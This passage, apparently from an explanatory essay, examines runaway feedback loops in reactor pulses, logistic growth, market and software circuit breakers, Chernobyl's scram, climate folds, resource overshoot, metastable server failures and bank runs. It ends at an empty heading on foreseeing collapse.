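The power peaks when E reaches ρ′/γ, where the heating has cancelled the reactivity beyond prompt criticality and prompt growth stops. The fuel keeps heating up because the power is still high, and the power returns to zero only at E = 2ρ′/γ. The fuel's total temperature rise is therefore twice its rise at the peak. A mild epidemic overshoots in the same way, because there too a large stock, here of neutrons, remains when the gain reaches one. The last equation is also a logistic equation for E, with 2ρ′/γ as its ceiling and the moment of peak power as its midpoint.

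That ceiling does not depend on the neutron time l. Shortening this loop delay makes the pulse sharper and its peak higher but does not change the final temperature. *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes one type of TRIGA fuel with a neutron time of about 19 millionths of a second instead of 39. This fuel produces higher peaks from the same reactivity, but no more energy.

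The IAEA text also reproduces the record of a pulse from January 2003. The operators had inserted 1.994 dollars of reactivity, just under one dollar more than prompt criticality requires. The power rose to 523 megawatts, and the pulse was above half that level for 21.7 milliseconds. At its fastest, the power was multiplying by e, about 2.7, every 6.4 milliseconds. From this time alone the model predicts a width of 22.5 milliseconds. Combined with the peak power, it predicts an energy of 13.4 megawatt-seconds, and the instruments recorded 12.6. With IAEA's values for a typical TRIGA, prompt growth would cease after the fuel had warmed by an average of 70 °C, and the total rise would be 139 °C. (The recorded maximum was 259 °C, since the hottest fuel heats up well beyond the average.)

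The agreement is good for a model that ignores delayed neutrons and heat loss and treats γ as constant. Svajger and colleagues compared it with a more complete computer model, using pulses from a reactor in Slovenia since 1991, and found that the simple model overestimates the peak and underestimates the energy relative to the fuller one. The peak is hard to predict in any case, because if each of the reactor's properties is independently uncertain by 10 percent, the peak power of a three-dollar pulse is uncertain by 59 percent.

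By the end of the pulse, the heating has removed 2ρ′ of reactivity, while the rod added ρ′ plus one dollar. In the model, a pulse of less than two dollars therefore leaves the reactor slightly above k = 1, and it keeps running at a modest power. A larger pulse leaves it below k = 1, but Ravnik points out that the power would return once the fuel had cooled. In either case, operators insert the control rods about five seconds after the pulse.

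Saturation guarantees a limit to growth, but that limit may be too high to be safe. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a safety analysis in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calculates how large a pulse some newer TRIGA fuels can take before their hottest point exceeds 1,100 °C. In the worst case, the limit is only 1.90 dollars of reactivity. This figure is deliberately cautious because it assumes heavily used fuel, a reactor already running at a megawatt and a hottest point that heats up 3.69 times as much as the average. The IAEA reports that standard TRIGA fuel has withstood many pulses of 4 dollars. In tests in Idaho on reactors with aluminium-uranium plates, by contrast, a pulse of 2.40 dollars damaged the fuel and one of 3.60 dollars violently destroyed the core.

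### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential one. All three quantities in the table below start at 1 and have the same initial growth rate, which would double a quantity with no limit in each period.

| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
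| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 943 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

After six periods, a tenfold difference in the ceiling has changed the total by about 5 percent. An observer whose measurements are off by 5 percent could not tell the first column from the last. By the tenth period the difference is obvious, but the quantity with the lower ceiling is already halfway to it.

Sandberg and colleagues tested how well a forecaster could estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from early data. They took a curve with a ceiling of 1, measured it at five moments before the midpoint and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first three true values were all below 0.05, so the errors were as large as the signal. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate in advance. Both averages were close to the true ceiling, but the uncertainty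 in any single trial was far larger. The estimates also benefited from a prior assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling of a logistic curve when the data covered only the early and middle stages. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis in which early data constrained the growth rate but hardly the ceiling, and late data did the reverse.

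The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling gravitate towards twice the current level, which puts the midpoint close to the present. They advise treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance from the outset. In one of their examples, a July 2020 forecast put total COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases.

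More precise measurements would help only if the curve really were logistic. Three exact points determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling. But Sandberg and colleagues construct another S-shaped curve that is purely exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point cannot be used to predict where it will level off. Something similar can happen in a real population. In one of their simulations, a disease spreads first through a tenth of the population and only later through the rest. Two versions with different levels of immunity produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

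A forecaster therefore needs to identify what will limit the growth and measure it separately. The operators of a TRIGA can calculate the final temperature before they fire the rod, because they know from earlier experiments how much reactivity each degree of warming removes. They could not get that number from the first milliseconds of a pulse, because two reactors with the same ρ′ and l but different temperature coefficients would start with the same rise in power and end at different temperatures.

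## How well do circuit breakers stop a runaway loop?

Saturation ends a TRIGA reactor's pulse without intervention. Where saturation would come too late to prevent damage, designers add a breaker, which breaks the feedback loop when a measured quantity crosses a set level. House wiring, stock exchanges, nuclear reactors and computer networks all have breakers, and their record is mixed. A five-second pause probably helped end a crash in US share futures in 2010. A Chinese trading halt in 2016 may have hastened the fall it was meant to stop, and the emergency shutdown at Chernobyl in 1986 probably raised the reactor's power at first.

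### From the fuse to the trip level

A fuse is a thin strip of metal that melts when too much current passes through it. Someone then has to replace it, whereas a circuit breaker only needs resetting, as COMSOL's *Electrodynamics of a Power Switch* points out. *How Does a Circuit Breaker Work?* describes two ways of tripping one. An electromagnet reacts at once to the very high current of a short circuit, while a heat-sensitive element reacts to a moderate overload that persists. A motor can therefore draw a large current for a second as it starts, but not for long enough to overheat the wires. (An overload isn't always a runaway. It becomes one if hot wires damage their insulation and the damage lets more current through.)

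Any circuit breaker needs a quantity to measure, a level at which to trip, a response faster than the loop, independence from the loop, and a rule for resetting. A household breaker measures current and trips at a level above normal use but below what the wires can stand. It is independent because it still works when everything else on the circuit has failed. A person resets it, ideally after finding the fault.

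How fast a breaker must act depends on the doubling time. If a quantity doubles every T seconds and the breaker takes D seconds to act, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) after the trip, so the trip level must be below the danger level by at least that factor. Fermi's pile took almost two minutes to double its neutron count, so a rod that took one second to fall would have let the count rise by 0.6 percent. Just past prompt criticality, the power of a water-cooled reactor can grow 22,000-fold in a second, so no usable trip level is low enough.

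### Selling that causes more selling

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 percent. Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a technique for limiting a fund's losses. Funds using it sold more index futures, contracts that track the value of a basket of shares, as prices fell. These sales pushed futures below the price of the shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which lowered share prices and led the insurers to sell again.

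Suppose a 1 percent fall in prices makes portfolio insurers sell $1 billion of futures, and each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5 percent. The loop gain is then 0.5, so bad news that would have lowered prices by 5 percent lowers them by 10 percent. If half the buyers then withdraw and the same sale lowers prices by 1 percent, the gain reaches one. Buyers tend to withdraw when prices fall, so the gain can rise as the fall continues, which is the reverse of saturation. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such price spirals to bank runs. Portfolio insurance can't have been the whole cause of the 1987 crash, because shares also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used it.

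Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of the daily return on a share or index, create a similar loop today. For every 1 percent move, a fund that promises double the return must trade an amount equal to 2 percent of its assets, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) describes how a market changes as this loop strengthens. At low gain, traders who bet against mispricing absorb the funds' orders. At higher gain, random price movements enter the closing price, although the errors still shrink from one day to the next. Beyond a last threshold, the model has no ordinary equilibrium price. (The paper measures loop gain on its own scale, so that threshold is not at one.)

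After the 1987 crash, a presidential commission under Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers. According to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, the commission wanted a "time-out" that would inhibit panic and publicise the excess of sell orders, to attract buyers looking for a bargain. If those buyers come, each sale moves the price less and the loop gain falls. The first rules, from 1988, halted US trading for an hour after the Dow fell 250 points (then 12 percent) and for two hours after it fell 400 points (then 19 percent), according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges prepared for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

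### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the next half hour in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. These resales added to the volume, so the program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identified this loop as the origin of the crash.

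The gain of the volume loop is 0.09 times the number of trades resulting from each contract the program sells. If each contract changed hands five times, counting the first sale, the gain would be 0.45 and the loop would multiply total volume by 1.8. At about eleven trades per contract, the gain would reach one. In one 15-second interval, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 percent in the same 15 seconds.

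At 2:45:28 an automatic system at the futures exchange, CME, paused trading for five seconds. The system pauses trading when a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would push the price too far. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then recovered. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 as prices rose, but the pause had given buyers time to return, so each further sale moved the price less.

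The timing is consistent with the pause having stopped the fall, but a single event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it. CME disputed how much the fund had contributed to the crash, since the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's volume. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

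Trading in individual shares had no such pause, and prices there kept falling after futures had begun to recover. CFTC and SEC staff counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. The market-wide breaker didn't trip because the Dow fell only about 9 percent at its lowest, and the first threshold was 10 percent. The rules at the time also didn't allow a halt at that threshold after 2:30 pm, so a slightly deeper fall wouldn't have tripped it either. US exchanges later added price limits for individual shares and, in 2012, lowered the market-wide thresholds to 7, 13 and 20 percent of the S&P 500.

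### Halts in 1997, 2016 and 2020

The US market-wide breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997. Exchanges had by then raised its thresholds to falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow, but the index had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.54 percent. Trading stopped for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, since the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945 and there was little sign that buyers were running out. Selling may have increased because the second threshold was close and traders knew that reaching it would end trading for the day.

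China adopted a similar design in January 2016. A fall of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) report in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that both levels tripped on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. Both tripped again on 7 January, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The authorities suspended the breaker that day. Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge the breaker a failure in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (2025).

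The current US rule sets its levels further apart. Falls of 7 and 13 percent each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends it for the day. The market hit the first level four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, but never reached the second.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
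| 16 | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and second-to-second price movements soon settled at the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the industry, also judged the halts favourably. But the exchanges in the working group were assessing their own rules, with trading firms as advisers. Three of the halts also began within six minutes of the 9:30 am opening, when prices move more than later in the morning, so some calming would have happened anyway.

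*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares the change around an event with the change in a comparison group. The halts raised volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading reopened. They also increased trading volume and purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Apart from some extra turbulence, this is roughly what Brady's commission had hoped for. Evidence from halts in single shares is also mixed, but in a different way. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a halt may not improve trading in the share itself but, in a falling market, keeps poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares.

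The halts also revealed a slow link. CME staff stopped the related futures by hand, after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. In a crash like that of 2010, when prices fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds, a minute would be too long. (CME's own automatic pause doesn't depend on the call.)

### Does a breaker attract the fall?

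Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, because they won't be able to sell during it. Their sales push prices closer to the level that triggers the halt, which gives others the same reason to sell. This positive feedback loop, which the circuit breaker creates, is called the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang modelled a market with two kinds of investor, who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can reduce their debts by selling whenever the price falls. If the market closes until the end of the period, they can't sell, and the shares may be worth very little when the period ends, so any debt could ruin them. They therefore pay off all their debts by the time the market closes. The price then has to fall to what the pessimists are willing to pay, however small their share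 of total wealth.

Suppose that optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90. Without a breaker, the price is the average of the two values, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth, the share costs $99, and closing the market lowers the price by 9.1 percent to the pessimists' $90. If the two groups are equally wealthy, the share costs $95 and the price falls by 5.3 percent. This is why the breaker in the model increases volatility most when pessimists are few. Investors foresee the drop, so the optimists begin to sell before the price reaches the level that trips the breaker.

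In the model, the breaker makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices less common, which is what regulators want. It also lowers prices generally and makes them more volatile during the day. An exchange that sets its trip level using records from years without a breaker will underestimate how often the breaker trips. Once the model's breaker trips, the market stays closed for the rest of the day, so the breaker is more like China's 7 percent rule than a 15-minute halt.

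The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds a test on real trades. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the test uses E-mini transactions from 2013 to 2020 and measures how far the market was from the nearest trip level at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and large downward moves became more likely. The test therefore doesn't depend on the few days when the breaker tripped. But a market that has already fallen 5 percent is usually volatile for other reasons too, so the pattern supports the model without proving that the breaker caused it.

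The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards it, at either the 7 or 13 percent threshold. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent, then rose again without triggering a halt. On the four days that month when trading did halt at 7 percent, the index fell further after reopening but didn't reach 13 percent. In April 2025 it lost about 6 percent in a day after the US announced new tariffs, again without triggering a halt. These are few cases, and a magnet effect could make halts more likely without causing one every time the index nears a threshold.

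Price limits, which forbid trades in a share beyond a set daily change, have been studied in larger samples. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011 and found that trading tended to calm down as prices approached the limit, especially after falls. It also cites a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did. Neither result applies directly to a halt of the whole market, because a limit on one share leaves investors free to sell the rest.

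What a circuit breaker measures may matter as much as the level at which it trips. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also derives a magnet effect from investors' expectations, and finds that the effect weakens if the breaker trips on volatility instead of price. Chen advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, and to set wider levels in markets that are normally volatile, such as China's. He saw no obvious disorder in March 2020 and thinks the US market would probably have been fine without the halts. CME's pause in 2010 already worked this way, responding to a chain of stop-loss orders rather than the size of the day's fall.

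### The shutdown at Chernobyl

Reactor operators call a rapid shutdown a scram. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops for any reason, the rods drop into the core within a few seconds, so a power failure triggers a scram instead of preventing one.

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had motor-driven control rods that moved at about 0.4 metres per second and took 18 to 20 seconds to enter fully. The core also had a strong positive loop. The cooling water mainly absorbed neutrons and wasn't needed to slow them, because graphite blocks did that. When some of the water turned to steam, the core absorbed fewer neutrons, k rose, and the extra heat boiled more water. At low power, this raised k more than the heating of the fuel lowered it.

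A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each control rod and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully withdrawn, about 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. This water absorbed neutrons, and a descending rod replaced it with graphite, so the bottom of the core lost absorption before the absorber entering at the top could compensate. At 0.4 metres per second, the exchange took about three seconds. In normal operation, other rods already partly inserted would have outweighed the effect.

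By the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running at low power for a test. At 1:23:40 they pressed the shutdown button. Alarms for excessive power sounded about three seconds later, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor. A 1992 review for the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor, though investigators have also considered other possible triggers, such as failing pumps or a burst cooling tube.

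Physicists in Lithuania had already found this defect in 1983, when they measured the initial rise in reactivity while testing a reactor of the same type. After the accident, engineers redesigned the rods, shortened their travel time to about 12 seconds and added a separate system that acts in about 2.5 seconds.

### Breakers in software

Programs that depend on other programs over a network can fail in a chain. Suppose a shop's website sends ten requests a second to a payment service, which normally answers in a tenth of a second, so on average one request is in progress. If the service stops answering and each request times out after 30 seconds, the number in progress climbs towards 300. A website that can handle only 200 at once is full after 20 seconds, and then even customers who are just browsing can't get in. Users who try again add to the load.

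The circuit-breaker pattern, which the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in 2007, places a small program between a website and a service it calls. While the breaker is closed, it passes requests on and counts the failures. If too many fail, say half of the last 20, it opens and rejects further requests immediately, so the website can show an error message and keep running. After a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, it becomes half-open and lets a single request through. If that request succeeds, the breaker closes. Otherwise it opens again for another 30 seconds.

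A badly chosen trip level causes trouble here too. If a service spreads its data over ten machines and one breaks down, a tenth of all requests fail. A breaker set to trip at a 5 percent failure rate will cut off the nine healthy machines as well, and one set at 50 percent won't trip at all.

### When the loop closes again

A trading halt interrupts the feedback loop, but the loop's gain when trading resumes depends on what changed during the halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) shows this in a simulated market where mistaken orders and stop-loss orders arrive only during fixed periods, which keep running while trading is halted. Fewer such orders are left when trading resumes, so the halt prevents large price swings. This result depends on the assumption that the pressure to sell expires by itself. In China on 4 January 2016, selling pressure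 outlasted the 15-minute halt, whereas in the E-mini market in 2010 buyers returned within seconds.

Breakers have therefore worked best when the pressure was temporary or when someone could repair the fault before closing the loop. They do little to stop a fall in prices that reflects lasting bad news, because the sellers still want to sell when trading resumes. They can make matters worse if people foresee the trip and act on it, as the magnet effect implies. A wider gap between trip levels reduces this risk. Breakers can also do harm if opening the loop briefly raises its gain, as it did at Chernobyl, and a test under the worst starting conditions can reveal this fault.

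Most market halts end after a fixed time, without any test like the trial request in software. US exchanges have moved closer to such a test. Since October 2020, index futures have reopened ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so traders can see a market price before they trade shares. But the shares reopen on schedule even if the futures are still falling.

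## Why do some loops end in collapse instead of levelling off?

A runaway that levels off ends near its highest level. In a collapse, the system falls to a much lower or different state and often stays there after the original cause has gone. This can happen because worsening conditions remove the stable state the system was in, because growth uses up something it depends on, or because a brief fault starts a loop that keeps the system broken.

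### Two stable states and a fold

A short equation shows how a stable state can disappear:

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

Here x is the state of the system and r is an outside condition, such as the amount of sunlight. The x term is a positive loop, and the −x³ term is a negative loop that strengthens as x moves away from zero. At r = 0, the system is in balance at x = −1, 0 and 1. A small deviation from one of these points grows at a relative rate of 1 − 3x², with x taken at that point. This rate is −2 at both outer points, so deviations shrink there, and +1 at the middle point, so they grow there. The system is bistable, meaning it has two stable states under the same conditions. It ends at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below.

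Suppose the system is in the upper state and r slowly falls from 0. By r = −0.3, the upper state has fallen from 1 to 0.79, and the unstable state has risen from 0 to 0.34. They meet at r = −0.385, where 1 − 3x² = 0 and x = 0.577. Below that value of r, neither state exists, and the system drops to about −1.15, the only remaining balance point. Mathematicians call the meeting point a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation.

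The loop gain at the upper state is the strength of the positive loop divided by that of the negative loop, which is 1/(3x²). It is one third at x = 1 and reaches one at the fold. A saturated loop is stable because its marginal gain has fallen below one, but worsening conditions can raise that gain again.

Returning r to −0.3, or even to zero, doesn't bring the upper state back. The system stays in the lower state until r reaches +0.385, then jumps up. Between the two folds, its state depends on its history, which is called hysteresis. Similarly, iron magnetised by a magnet stays magnetised after the magnet is removed, and demagnetising it takes heat or an opposing field.

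### A planet that freezes over

In *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth* (1969), the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko found a fold of this kind in a model of the Earth's ice. The model balances the heat budget of each band of latitude. A band absorbs the sunlight it doesn't reflect, loses more heat to space when it is warmer, and exchanges heat with the rest of the planet in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the planet's average. Ice covers every band at least as cold as today's ice edge, which is at about 72° north. The ice-covered bands reflect 62 percent of sunlight, compared with 32 percent for the ice-free ones.

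If the ice could not spread, 1 percent less sunlight would cool the planet by 1.5 °C. When Budyko let it spread, the planet cooled by 5 °C for a 1 percent reduction and 9 °C for 1.5 percent. By the amplification formula, the loop gain rises from an average of 0.7 over the first percent to 0.81 over the next half percent. With 1.6 percent less sunlight, the ice reaches a latitude of about 50° and then advances to the equator without any further dimming. Budyko also found that once ice has reached low enough latitudes, it keeps advancing even under more sunlight than the Earth receives today.

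William Sellers independently published a similar model in the same year. Budyko had wanted to explain the recent ice ages by volcanic dust, an argument that Schrag calls false in *A Faulty Foundation Supports a Powerful Idea*. The two stable climates have much better support. *Lévy-noise versus Gaussian-noise-induced Transitions in the Ghil-Sellers Energy Balance Model* (2021) lists more complex climate models that also produce them, and geologists have found evidence that the Earth froze over about 650 million years ago.

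The position of the fold is much less certain. *Diffusive Heat Transport in Budyko's Energy Balance Climate Model* (2016) puts it at roughly 5 percent less sunlight. *Global Stability Properties of the Climate* (Lucarini and Bódai, 2019) uses a more detailed model, in which the warm climate disappears at 3.5 percent less sunlight than today and the frozen one at 5.5 percent more. Between those levels, either climate can persist. These thresholds also depend on greenhouse gases and on where the continents are.

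The hysteresis makes a frozen planet hard to thaw. The usual explanation of how the Earth escaped is that volcanoes kept emitting carbon dioxide while ice-covered rock absorbed very little of it. Over millions of years, the gas built up far beyond the level at which the planet had frozen.

A random push can also carry a system across the unstable state before it reaches the fold. When Lucarini and Bódai made the sunlight in their model fluctuate, the model switched between climates. With very weak fluctuations around today's average sunlight, it would eventually spend almost all its time frozen, although the first switch could take an extremely long time. They used the fluctuations to explore the model, so this isn't a forecast for the Earth.

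### Growth that uses up its own support

In the logistic model, bacteria in a sealed flask multiply more slowly as their food runs low. But if the limit acts late, growth can continue until too little is left to support what has grown. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where they fed on a thick layer of lichen. By 1963 there were about 6,000 reindeer, and they had eaten most of the lichen. After a severe winter, a count in 1966 found 42. When an epidemic overshoots, more people are infected, but the reindeer's overshoot destroyed pasture that takes decades to regrow.

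Exponential growth reaches such a limit with little warning. Suppose a country has enough ore for 500 years at its present rate of use, and use grows continuously at 5 percent a year. The ore then lasts ln(1 + 0.05 × 500)/0.05 ≈ 65 years. Thirteen years before it runs out, half is still in the ground. A second deposit of the same size would add only about 13 years.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study for the Club of Rome by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied this reasoning to the whole world. Their computer model, World3, connects population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. In its two main positive loops, more people have more children and more industrial capital allows more investment. In the best-known scenario, extracting resources takes a growing share of capital as the easy deposits run out. Eventually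 factories wear out faster than investment replaces them. Industry then supplies less to farms, food runs short and the death rate rises. Doubling the initial resources leads to a collapse from pollution instead.

Researchers have since compared the scenarios with what happened. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found that growth stops within about a decade in the two scenarios closest to the data, but only one of them, driven by pollution, is a collapse. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model itself, World3. They let a program vary 35 of its parameters to bring it closer to eight data series, mostly covering the previous 50 years, which reduced the total error by 18 percent. The new version still shows a collapse, between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion.

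This result is weaker than it sounds. The fit became worse for three of the eight series, including non-renewable resources, the sector that causes the collapse. The program also raised the labour force participation rate to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing, and they consider the model valid only while its variables are rising. The data come from that rising phase, and as with a logistic curve, the limit is hard to estimate from early growth.

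Economists objected from the start that World3 underestimates the effects of prices and substitution. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and develop alternatives. This negative loop acts long before the resource is gone. If the country in the example cut the ore needed per unit of output by 6 percent a year while output grew by 5 percent, its ore use would shrink by about 1 percent a year. All its future use would then equal about 100 years of use at the present rate, or a fifth of the deposit. If the cut were only 2 percent a year, use would still grow by 3 percent a year and the ore would last 92 years. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast substitution can happen and how long it can continue.

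The Yale economist William Nordhaus criticised the method in 1973 as measurement without data. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), he placed the study in a cycle of pessimism about growth that goes back to Malthus. In a 1972 review quoted in Resources for the Future's *Limits to the Growth Debate*, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker found the results very sensitive to highly uncertain assumptions. Defenders reply that the scenarios were never predictions, and that overshoot and collapse recur under many different assumptions. The price argument is also weaker where nobody owns or pays for the resource, as with clean air or fish in the open sea.

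### Servers that stay overloaded

In a computer network, a trigger such as a burst of traffic can overload a service, and a positive feedback loop can keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term metastable failure for this pattern.

The most common loop is a retry storm. In an example from the slides for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program then takes up part of the machine, which cuts capacity to 600. Requests wait in a queue until they time out, and the programs that sent them try again. If each is sent twice, the load rises to 1,400. When the other program finishes, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still too high. The server spends much of its time on requests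 whose senders have stopped waiting, which leads to more retries.

At 700 requests a second, this service has two stable states, one in which it answers promptly and one in which it answers almost everything too late. In the second state, retries double the original load, and the state lasts as long as the doubled load exceeds the service's capacity of 1,000. Reducing the original load from 700 to 600 doesn't end it, because retries bring the total back up to 1,200. Operators have to reduce the original load below 500, or reject requests until the queue is empty, before they let the load return to 700. Deliberately rejecting requests is called load shedding, and the software circuit breaker described earlier does it automatically. Raising capacity above 1,400 requests a second would also work.

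Operators accept the risk because running close to the limit is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90 percent of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

Researchers studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, most of them from public incident reports. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in the decade before the study were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors, including undetected bugs, accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers, and load spikes played a part in about 35 percent of incidents. Operators shed load directly in over 55 percent of cases, but that figure partly reflects how the researchers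 found cases, since heavy load shedding was one of the signs they used to identify metastable failures.

A large AWS outage in October 2025 followed the same pattern. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a bug deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, at 11:48 pm on 19 October. Engineers restored them by 2:25 am. In the meantime, the system that manages the physical servers that run customers' programs couldn't reach the database, and its leases on those servers gradually expired. Without a current lease, a server can't accept new customer programs.

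When the database came back, the management system tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. Each failure put more work in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure for it. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting new work and restarting the machines that ran the management system, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am. A backlog of network updates then caused further trouble, and launches of new servers were not fully normal until 1:50 pm. Recovery took more than eleven hours after a fault that had lasted just over two and a half hours.

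### Runs on banks

A bank can fail in a similar way, because withdrawals give other depositors a reason to withdraw. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model in 1983. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank invests the $10,000 in a project that returns 50 percent if it runs to the end. Money taken out of the project early earns nothing, but the bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw early, the bank pays out $2,200. The remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700, and each of the other 80 gets about $146.

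Waiting pays only if enough others wait. If 72 people withdraw early, the remaining 28 get about $111 each. If 73 withdraw, the remaining 27 get about $109 each, less than the $110 they could have had by withdrawing early. Someone who expects at least 73 withdrawals should therefore withdraw too. If everyone reasons this way, the bank runs out of money after 90 payments of $110 and a last one of $100, even though the project is sound. The bank has two stable outcomes, 20 withdrawals and 100 withdrawals, and the threshold between them acts as the unstable state.

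Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because depositors get their money whatever the others do. In the model, a bank can also stop a run by announcing that it will allow only 20 withdrawals. Depositors who don't need cash then know that the project will finish, so they wait. The limit works less well if nobody knows how many people need the money.

About 94 percent of the deposit money at Silicon Valley Bank in California was uninsured because it was above the limit of $250,000 per customer. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning. Two days later the US government guaranteed all its deposits.

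Unlike the sound bank in the model, Silicon Valley Bank held bonds that had fallen in value by roughly as much as its entire capital, because interest rates had risen. If depositors had stayed, it could have hidden this loss for years by holding the bonds until they were repaid in full. Without both the loss and the run, the bank would not have failed that week. The loop was also unusually fast, because many customers were start-ups with the same investors, who could warn them all within hours, and depositors could move their money by phone.

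### Can anyone see a collapse coming?

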